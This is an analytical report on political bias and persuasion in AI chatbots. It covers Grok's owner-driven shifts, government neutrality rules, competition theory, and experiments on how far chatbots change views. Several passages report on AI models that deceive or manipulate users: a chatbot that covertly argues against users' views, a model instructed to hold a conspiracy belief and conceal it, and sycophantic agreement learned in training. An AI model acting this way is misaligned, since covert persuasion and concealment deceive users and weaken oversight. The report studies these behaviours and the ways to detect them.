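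By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). xAI could therefore shift Grok's answers, but only clumsily. The same "politically incorrect" instruction led Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction for a time. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions answered about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini.

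Employees could change Grok too. In February 2025 it briefly stopped saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, which xAI blamed on one employee's unapproved edit (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May a staff member added a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public.

Grok later differed from the other models only on some topics. Chalmers University of Technology reports that in Sweden it differed most on migration, crime and gender. On climate, it leaned toward urgency, much like a small GPT model, according to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026). Grok also doesn't simply favour one party when it writes Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) found that 89 percent of its biographies of Republican politicians read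 as if they had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's versions, compared with 53 percent for Democrats. But its biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's, and Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent money got no extra help. The study's software can't fully separate taking a politician's side from describing that politician's views.

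Neutrality can also fall sharply between releases. In 2025, Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's paired test. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* and got 53 percent for Grok 4.3, while the leading models from Google and OpenAI scored about 90 percent. The two teams used different graders, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop at only one company.

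Most other owners don't seem to have changed their chatbots to match the politics of the day. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes 2025 tests of seven chatbots, in which Grok was the only mainstream one that had shifted noticeably since Trump's return. Gab's Arya was the most conservative of the seven, although it often leaned left in the Post's later test. Arya also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the Brookings questions and sometimes jumbled its words.

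### What governments can do

Trump's order on AI neutrality, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the chatbots companies sell to the public. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply it. New contracts must require models to be truthful, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies may ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes a company made to satisfy another government. They can end the contract if a company refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

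The order reflects one government's definition of neutrality. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the order's example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Brookings adds that the order's list of ideological biases includes the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias. A later government could write a different list, so a majority that wins an election can influence AI systems without persuading any raters.

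By October 2026, some federal buyers were applying the order more strictly than others. The Pentagon told its purchasing staff that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its clause after companies objected. It mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may now suspend a model at any time. The order has had little visible effect on public chatbots so far, since most still leaned left in the Post's test in June.

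China's government goes further. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared two American and two Chinese models by having them write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and in Chinese. The results for the 30 issues concerning China were as follows.

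| Model | Country | Wholly positive texts, English | Wholly positive texts, Chinese | Refusals, English | Refusals, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.0% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | US | 7.0% | 16.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.9% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | China | 6.3% | 29.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The Chinese models were more favourable or neutral than the American ones on the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and censorship of entertainment. They also refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if developers were following rules meant for a Chinese audience. DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly but later refused them.

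However, the rules can't explain everything in the table. The American models also became much more positive about China when they wrote in Chinese, and across all 60 issues the language of the request mattered slightly more than the developer's country. This is probably because models learn from Chinese text that censors have already filtered. If so, a government can influence foreign models that it doesn't control. Meta's Oversight Board raised the same worry after finding chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The American models have their own bias, since they were more favourable to the United States and more critical of China than the Chinese models were.

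### What customers can do

Businesses that build on a model can often get past its neutrality by giving it instructions. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Convovo got GPT and Grok to name candidates through a developer interface, although the companies' consumer apps refused the same question. Even in the developer interface, small changes had a large effect. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered.

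Ordinary users can do something similar by insisting. Most of the chatbots in the Brookings study picked an option from the list after one or two reminders, although Gemini kept refusing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did.

A single customer's instructions affect only the people who use that customer's product. In a campaign's speechwriting tool, such instructions are harmless, and even useful to dissenters. They matter more if the customer is a government office, because the people who apply to it can't choose a different assistant.

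### Training for even-handedness

The same methods that slant a model can also make it fairer. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, studied bias that can be seen only by comparing answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to do the same for Islam, it declined to attack the religion and instead criticised particular laws and movements.

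Models were scored on whether their tone was equally fair to both sides and on whether their answers were directly helpful. Both measures are necessary because a model that hedges about everything does well on tone and badly on helpfulness, while a model that argues eagerly for whatever the user wants does the opposite. Instructions alone didn't solve this problem. Anthropic's published prompt for even-handedness improved Claude's tone score but lowered its helpfulness score by about the same amount.

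Their training method rewards both qualities. For each topic used to train tone, Google's Gemini wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, then rated the model's new answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A rating of 3 earned the highest reward, but an unhelpful answer earned nothing. Training on a separate set of prompts rewarded direct help. After about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, rose from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's paired test, ahead of every commercial model they tried.

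This is encouraging because it suggests that a lack of even-handedness is a choice companies could correct cheaply. But "balanced" here means halfway between two answers that another company's model wrote, mostly on American disputes. Phan and colleagues accept that the midpoint is not always the consensus view. A developer could presumably use the same method to produce a mild, consistent lean to the right by giving the highest reward to 4 instead of 3. Harris and colleagues' result also suggests that later training could erode the improvement.

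### What makes neutrality last

Published rules make it easier to prove that somebody has changed a model. The Times could trace Grok's shift to specific instructions because it had xAI's old system prompts. Owners can also be embarrassed into backing down when a model departs from their stated aims. When users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering, xAI said this was not right for a "truth-seeking AI" and told the model to stop, according to The Decoder (2025). But publishing prompts is not enough, because a slant that comes from training doesn't appear in them.

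Outside tests can detect changes that companies don't announce. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked a model the same open questions before and after a change in its hidden instructions, then tested whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance. Some of the instructions made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The method was right in 95 to 100 percent of cases, including all 50 that used Grok 4's real system prompt. It doesn't show the direction of a change, though, and it would miss a slant that was there from the start. Auditors would still need tests of content, such as the paired test, and Brookings found no industry-wide standard for these.

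Rules and tests work only if somebody other than the owner can act on the result. A second approval inside xAI might have stopped the two employees' edits, but it would not have stopped Musk. A government that buys models can demand corrections, but it may demand the wrong ones. Competition limits the damage, since other companies' models stayed roughly where they were when Grok's answers shifted. Downloadable models spread control the furthest, because no company can alter a copy that somebody already has. But a government can also retrain its own copy in private, without following published rules or facing outside tests.

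## Do personalization and competing providers keep views diverse?

People who disliked Grok's new answers in 2025 could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini instead. The fear of permanent majority rule depends on the majority's will shaping all the AI systems that matter, so the case for it is much weaker if people can choose among assistants that really differ. Computer scientists, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, have worked out when such a choice protects users from providers that don't share their interests.

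### How opposite biases cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI assistants made by drug companies. Suppose companies A and B each sell one drug and offer an assistant. Half of the doctor's patients do better on drug A and half on drug B, but only the assistants can tell which drug suits a given patient. The right drug is worth 10 points to the doctor, and the wrong one is worth 4. Each company cares about the patients as much as she does, but it also gains 4 points when she prescribes its own drug and loses 4 when she prescribes the other. If *u* is the doctor's payoff and *b* is the 4 points company A gains or loses, company A's total payoff is *u* + *b* and company B's is *u* − *b*.

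| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor's average (*u*) | Company A's average (*u* + *b*) | Company B's average (*u* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A for everyone | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Drug B for everyone | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| The right drug for each patient | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If company A had the only assistant, the assistant would recommend drug A to everyone, because company A averages 11 that way and only 10 if the advice is accurate. Company A can't keep this up once company B has an assistant too. Company B averages 3 while the doctor follows company A's advice. If company B's assistant starts recommending the right drug every time, she switches to it and company B's average rises to 10. The doctor then gets accurate advice even though both companies are as biased as before.

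More generally, suppose the market had settled while the doctor was still getting worse advice than the best possible assistant would give. Either company could win her over by offering that assistant. If neither does, offering it must not raise either *u* + *b* or *u* − *b*. These add up to 2*u*, so offering it wouldn't raise *u* either. But the best assistant by definition raises *u*, so the market can't have settled there.

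The same reasoning works for any number of providers if some weighted sum of their interests, with no negative weights, equals the user's interests. In the example, each provider's weight is one half. The providers can all be biased, but their biases have to point in different directions.

### A pressure that every provider shares

Now suppose the government dislikes drug B and fines both companies 20 points whenever the doctor prescribes it. Call this shared pressure *m*. The companies now want *u* + *b* + *m* and *u* − *b* + *m*, which average to *u* + *m*. The companies' own biases still cancel, but the government's does not, and no positive mix of the two companies' interests will remove it. Company B averages 3 if every patient gets drug A, but would average 0 by giving accurate advice, because it would be fined for half the patients. So it stays quiet, and the doctor prescribes drug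 A to everyone.

A shared pressure can also be too weak to matter. Company B gains 14 points more when a patient who needs drug B gets it than when that patient gets drug A, so a fine of less than 14 points would not have silenced the company.

A law that binds every provider, like China's rules on generative AI, is the clearest case of a shared pressure. Customers could create one too. If most people threatened to leave any company whose assistant helped a hated group, every company would face the same threat, whatever its owner's politics. Competition therefore protects people much better from an owner's eccentric views than from a government or a united majority.

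The proof also assumes that users can tell which assistant serves them best. El and Zou (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to win over audiences in settings such as advertising and elections, and found that this could make them less trustworthy, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. If users reward the assistant they enjoy most, competition will make assistants more enjoyable, but not necessarily better at serving them.

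### When everyone gets the same assistant

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from one user to many. The paper compares providers that can treat each user differently with providers that must offer everyone the same assistant. It calls a market settled when no provider could gain by changing its assistant while the others stayed the same.

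With personalization, the guarantee holds for every user in every settled market if two conditions are met. Each provider's interests must divide into separate parts, one for each user's decisions, and each user's interests must be a positive mix of the parts that concern them. Only some providers have to meet these conditions. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

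A less obvious limit is that the theorem guarantees each user only what a perfectly loyal provider could offer using the information all these providers share. If only one company's assistant has access to the best arguments for a small religion, the theorem doesn't ensure that believers will hear them.

Without personalization, the guarantee can fail completely. The researchers prove this with an abstract example similar to this one. Two voters, one Red and one Blue, don't know where their polling place is and won't vote unless someone tells them. Each party owns an assistant that can give the location. The Red party gains 1 point if the Red voter votes and 2 points if the Blue voter stays at home, and the Blue party's points are the reverse. If each assistant must answer everyone alike, the Red party gets 1 point by answering and 2 by keeping silent. The Blue party faces the same choice,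 so both keep silent and nobody votes. If the assistants can answer people differently, each party tells its own voter.

The silence is possible but not inevitable. If both assistants were already answering, neither party would gain by stopping alone, because the voters could still ask the other assistant.

Identical assistants are safer if every provider basically wants its users to do well, though the proof needs some further conditions. But adding one more user can undo that safety. In one example from the research, a provider tells its only user everything until a second user arrives whom it doesn't want to inform. It then tells neither of them anything. Similarly, a company that distrusted one group might make its assistant avoid a subject with everybody.

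They tested their conditions on OpinionQA, a dataset that compares language models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The groups stood in for users and the models for providers. A weighted mix of models matched each group's opinions better than the best single model or a plain average. The match improved as they added models, though each addition helped less than the one before. Among political groups, "very conservative" people were consistently the hardest to match, and Mormons and Jews depended heavily on particular models. If the one provider that suits a small group closed or changed its model, that group would lose much more than the majority.

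This test measures whether models' opinions are varied enough. It doesn't show whether competition works, because the models weren't competing for users. It also assumes that people are better served by the answers their own group gives most often. A Mormon who disagrees with most other Mormons would count as well served by an assistant that took the usual Mormon view.

### What personalization does in practice

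Real assistants personalize much less than the theory allows. Before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project audited 160 ChatGPT users. They ran each question through each participant's account twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. They repeated each setting because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

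With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory would therefore move the answers given to a typical Democrat and a typical Republican less than 0.2 points further apart. The change came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Two of the 576 answers openly recommended a candidate, both with memory on.

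Some individual changes were much larger. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with it on, and the answer with memory on recommended the Democrat.

The researchers call their results preliminary. They studied one company's product in five states, and they may have underestimated personalization, because ChatGPT can often access a user's full name and rough location even with memory off.

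Stronger profiles seem to produce clearer differences. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts Republican or Democratic opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked eight questions about other subjects. The Republican accounts got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the Democratic ones got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". A blank account's answers were closest to those of one of the Democratic accounts. Conservatives may therefore have more to gain from personalization, because the default already suits liberals better. With so few accounts and questions, though, some of the differences could be due to chance.

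Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study which found that chatbots' answers about the 2024 election tended to shift when users mentioned facts such as "I am a Democrat". Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that developers could make political information fairer by avoiding personalized responses and encouraging more back-and-forth. Collina and colleagues find that personalization protects users, but their theorem is about whether people get what serves their own purposes, while Cen is concerned with whether voters get a fair account of an election.

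Personalization can also keep a society's views varied while narrowing what each person hears. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents simulations of writing style in which shared models reduce variety to low levels and personalization can preserve it. If personalization has the same effect on opinions, a believer in a small religion would be less likely to drift toward the majority. But members of the majority would also hear less of the believer's case, which Mill thought they needed to hear. That would make it harder for the minority to become a majority.

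### How alike are the assistants?

Having a choice of providers does little to keep views diverse if their assistants all give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. Answers to the same question from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

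Answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity in the original study came from the shared question. The shared question doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

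Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may be reflecting a human habit.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared 23 downloadable models with human volunteers by giving the models 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that the volunteers had already answered.

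| Who answered the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |

Switching to another model therefore gives more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking another person. In 12 of the 13 languages, different models' answers resembled one another more than different people's answers did. The exception was Basque, in which some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text. The human figure is based on only about three answers per prompt, and Davey and colleagues report the comparison between different models on only one measure of similarity.

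Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much such findings depend on the baseline. Two students who both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will often agree without copying each other. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question in a large multiple-choice test, most of the apparent excess agreement between models shrank, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess agreement disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' models.

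Most of this research is about metaphors, product descriptions and exam questions, not politics. In The Washington Post's test, OpenAI's model usually took one side and Gemini almost always gave both, so a user who switched between them would notice the difference. But even Grok and Gab's Arya leaned left more often than right, so providers seem to differ more in how often they take a side than in which side they take.

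Shared training text may explain this, and it would act like the pressure *m*. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a small model to follow instructions and included just one metaphor about time, comparing it to a sandwich. The model never adopted that metaphor and compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. The researchers conclude that models learn their most common answers from the original text, before any preference training, and that later training mostly reveals or strengthens them. If so, rival companies' models that learn from much the same text will tend to share the same common answers. These answers can still be changed. The model did adopt the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by rewording the request.

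Different providers' models may also leave out the same things. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models largely agree with one another about which parts of a text matter, but only weakly with human readers. People often disagree about this too. Still, someone comparing three assistants' news summaries might find the same omission in all three and take that as confirmation that the missing material was unimportant.

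### Concentration and downloadable models

Differences between models protect diversity only if people use different models. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 leading models and 25 American physicians 50 medical dilemmas in which either choice was reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians made the same choice. The models' priorities also varied, and most fell within the range of the physicians' own. But each model was extremely consistent. In a typical case, 11 of the 12 never changed their own recommendation when the researchers asked ten times.

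When most people consult the same AI assistant, the advice they get becomes more uniform, but it doesn't necessarily agree with the majority view. Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 on a case, and 80 percent of patients consult one assistant that always recommends the more popular choice. If the other patients get advice that splits as the physicians did, 91 percent of all patients will hear the same recommendation. If the assistant always recommends the less popular choice instead, 89 percent will hear that one.

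A share of 80 percent is realistic. Evertune, which analyses conversations with AI, reported that 70 to 85 percent of the people who asked chatbots about the American parties or the 2026 midterms used ChatGPT, with Gemini second. These are a vendor's figures, but three companies also dominate the market for business use.

Chatbots are also only one source of political information. In surveys, 8 to 40 percent of American adults say they have used AI for election information, depending on the question, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. In another survey, 65 percent said they at least sometimes saw AI summaries in search results. People who see these summaries may never have chosen an assistant, so competition among assistants does less to diversify the views they see.

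Downloadable models make it easier for a small group, such as a church or a political party, to retrain an assistant and run it for its members. This could be a real obstacle to uniformity, though for now it is mostly a possibility. Collina and colleagues treat a downloadable model as the case in which everyone gets the same assistant, which is accurate until somebody retrains it. The 23 models that Davey and colleagues compared were all downloadable, yet they resembled one another more than people did.

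Developers can also build in more variety from the start. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the preferences of 21 leading models varied far less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. In the paper's own experiment, models gave less toxic answers whether they were trained on all the raters' judgments or on the majority's verdict, but the reduction was roughly 53 percent larger with all the judgments, so making those models safer did not require discarding dissenting ratings.

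### What a choice of assistants protects

The writer Ramez Naam prefers a world in which almost everyone has access to many different AIs to one with a single supremely powerful AI. He expects accidents and misuse in the world he prefers, but he chooses it because concentrated power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes. His argument is strongest where dissent depends on ideas and information. The couple who want to teach their children at home can ask another assistant and get a confident case for doing so, along with a timetable. If an idea survives in even one assistant, or on one person's hard drive, people can still rediscover it, as Mill thought they must for truth to prevail. The default version of the fear assumes that such ideas fade from view, and competition makes that much less likely.

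But a better assistant does not get the couple a permit if the education ministry decides who receives one. Nationalists in Derry had plenty of people to argue their case but lacked a fair share of council seats, and more persuasive leaflets would not have changed the ward boundaries. Facial recognition at a university gate in Tehran would still identify a woman even if she had five assistants that agreed with her. Votes, legal rights and physical safety depend on institutions, so people can lose all three even when every opinion is easy to find.

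Personalization could even make dissenters easier to find. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu discussed abortion with ChatGPT from one of their accounts, it saved a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". Such notes would help ChatGPT give users answers they like better, but a government that could demand the company's records could use them to identify people who hold that view. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no such record with a company.

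## How much can a majority-leaning default change what people think?

A couple who want to teach their children at home can find an assistant that argues their case, but they have to look for one. People with no strong opinion about schooling will probably ask the assistant they already use. In the version of the fear that concerns default assistants, that assistant leans slightly toward the majority. To make the majority permanent, the lean would have to stop a rival majority from ever forming.

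### Eight weeks with a tilted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a lean of this kind in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

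Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users.

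If the groups were equal in size, chance could have moved the estimate by up to 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier views. The covert chatbot's true effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but either way it would be far smaller than the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot also pushed everyone, but a majority-leaning assistant would push only the people who disagree with the majority. In a country split 55 to 45, the same persuasion would move the national split by about half a point, though the lean might also keep some people in the majority from changing their minds.

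The result is a good guide to general assistants, whose users mostly ask about other things, but not to settings where the subject comes up all the time. A tutor that taught national history to the same children every week for ten years would give them much more exposure, and they might have no earlier opinion to defend.

Single conversations show a similar difference between a model that leans toward a side and one that argues for it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who had an ordinary informational conversation with a model did not move detectably toward its political position. The researchers could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to look for. When they instructed the model to argue for a side, it had a large effect on people's views.

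AI is very persuasive when it argues openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat world championship debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since trained experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An assistant that slips a slanted remark into a lesson plan has little room for that much information.

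Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power has not yet shown up in real politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. That difficulty protects people from a campaign's chatbot more than from a slanted default, because they already use their assistants by choice.

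### Assistants that help people write

Experiments with writing assistants give more reason to worry. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed the opinions they expressed in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and in a survey afterwards.

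*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up with 2,582 people, got a similar result with biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reported that participants tended not to notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed.

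These results don't contradict the eight-week experiment. Everyone who used a biased writing assistant was writing about the disputed subject and answered the survey immediately afterwards. In the field, the subject had to come up on its own. The writing experiments are therefore a better guide to pupils writing essays or officials drafting bills than to people who ask for recipes and travel advice.

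### Do warnings help?

If dissenters know that an assistant leans against them, they can warn one another. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans before they talked to a chatbot instructed to change their views. It said that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 percent without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Adding which side the chatbot would argue to the warning made no significant difference.

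In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied people who held a common misconception about economics, for example about rent control or trade deficits. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists.

| What people read before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
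| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training data lean toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with evidence of its chief executive's ties to that party | 0.86 |

The strongest message cut persuasion by 28 percent. A general notice that AI can be biased and that people should treat it as a helpful tool made almost no difference. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it described an intention to persuade, which may be why it worked.

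Warnings seem to work by making people argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued less, apparently because they saw its opinion as fixed, and its arguments persuaded them more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who received the strongest message wrote more and argued more.

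Dissenters may find a chatbot's arguments easier to resist than autocomplete's suggestions, because autocomplete gives them nobody to argue with and they accept its suggestions half-consciously while typing. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Scientific American that his team had warned people before and after the task and "nothing helped".

Majorities can use warnings too. The people DiGiuseppe and Robison warned held on more firmly to beliefs that most economists reject. A majority's leaders could likewise tell their supporters that a dissenting church's assistant is biased, which would make the assistant's arguments somewhat less persuasive.

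### Could small shifts add up?

A one-point shift is still one point however many people use the assistant, but scale matters because a common default pushes all its users in the same direction. The many other influences on voters partly cancel out. Among 100 million voters, one point is a million people, enough to decide a close election.

Small shifts could also add up over time if they last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on their attitude scale over five weeks, so 57 percent remained.

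Suppose a tilted assistant moves opinion by one fresh point every eight weeks, and each shift then fades at a steady rate.

| How long each shift lasts | Total shift after one year | Total shift after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent remains after a month | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 57 percent remains after five weeks | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| One-tenth never fades, and the rest fades as in the first row | 1.8 points | 7.6 points |
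| Nothing fades | 6.5 points | 65 points |

If shifts fade completely, a tilted default soon moves opinion as far as it can, and further years only hold it there. The last row is impossible in a country where only 45 percent disagree with the majority. The third row is the most worrying, because even if only a small part of each shift is permanent, those parts add up. These rates come from openly persuasive conversations, so covert shifts may fade faster or slower. They could last longer if dissenters fell silent, as Tocqueville feared, and nobody made the arguments that would bring people back.

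### When models learn from the opinions they shaped

An assistant that leans toward the majority view could also make later assistants lean further. If it makes the majority a little larger, raters' preferences may shift too, and companies will train the next assistant on those preferences.

Suppose opinion is split 55 to 45, and the companies train the assistant at a strength of 10, so that it gives the majority's answer 88 percent of the time. Suppose also that this lean raises majority support by one point, to 56 percent. The next assistant would then give the majority's answer about 92 percent of the time, which would raise support to about 56.1 percent. After that, almost nothing would change. The feedback between opinion and training adds only a tenth of a point because people respond so weakly to the assistant.

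If people responded about four times as strongly, a tiny lead in an evenly divided country could start to grow by itself. Even then, opinion would move by no more than about five points, unless part of the shift never faded. The example also assumes that the assistant leans toward the majority view, which most assistants don't reliably do.

In a second feedback loop, people publish what assistants write for them, and developers collect it to train new models. This could matter more than raters' opinions if, as Fortier and colleagues found, models get their most common answers from the original training text.

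*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a loop between human and AI values. The researchers trained language models on books, laws and newspapers from each century since the thirteenth, as stand-ins for the people of the time. An AI system learns from the stand-ins' preferences, and the stand-ins are then trained on its output. Each step represents a century, and the researchers compare the simulated path with the values in the historical texts.

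The simulation can help test whether a training method would slow moral change like the one that ended slavery. It can't show how fast a real society would become locked in, because the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI output the researchers feed to the models that stand in for people. Judging by the eight-week experiment, training on AI text probably changes a model far more readily than a chatbot changes a person.

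### Assistants that agree with everyone

Many assistants reinforce the views people already hold. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that preference training teaches models to agree with users because raters often prefer agreement. Their test of two models was small, but they cite research that found the same tendency in models from the major developers.

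A couple who say at the start that they believe in homeschooling may therefore get encouragement instead of mild discouragement, while someone who asks neutrally gets the default answer. Adapting to users' stated views in this way protects existing opinions better than it helps new ones spread. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that the system can look diverse overall while nobody has their own view challenged, but assistants that behave this way wouldn't be converting dissenters to the majority's side.

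### What dissenters keep

Dissenters still have other sources of information under a tilted default. The couple can read books, join a group of parents who teach at home, or use a different assistant. They can also publish their case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI instructed to promote a conspiracy theory raised people's belief in it, but that later corrections reversed the effect. Counter-arguments can undo AI persuasion if somebody is free to make them and people hear them.

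Dissenters can organise as well. A church can warn its members about an assistant's lean or run its own assistant. Customers can pressure a company by leaving. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, left-wing organisers in the United States began a "QuitGPT" campaign over AI companies' and executives' political donations.

Most importantly, dissenters can still vote. In Hungary, support for Fidesz fell from 54 percent in 2022 to 36.7 percent in 2026, while Tisza won 55.3 percent. Suppose a tilted default had moved 7.6 percent of all voters from Tisza to Fidesz, which is the total after ten years if a tenth of each shift never fades. Tisza would still have led by about 48 percent to 44. A shift of one or two points, which is more likely, would have made almost no difference.

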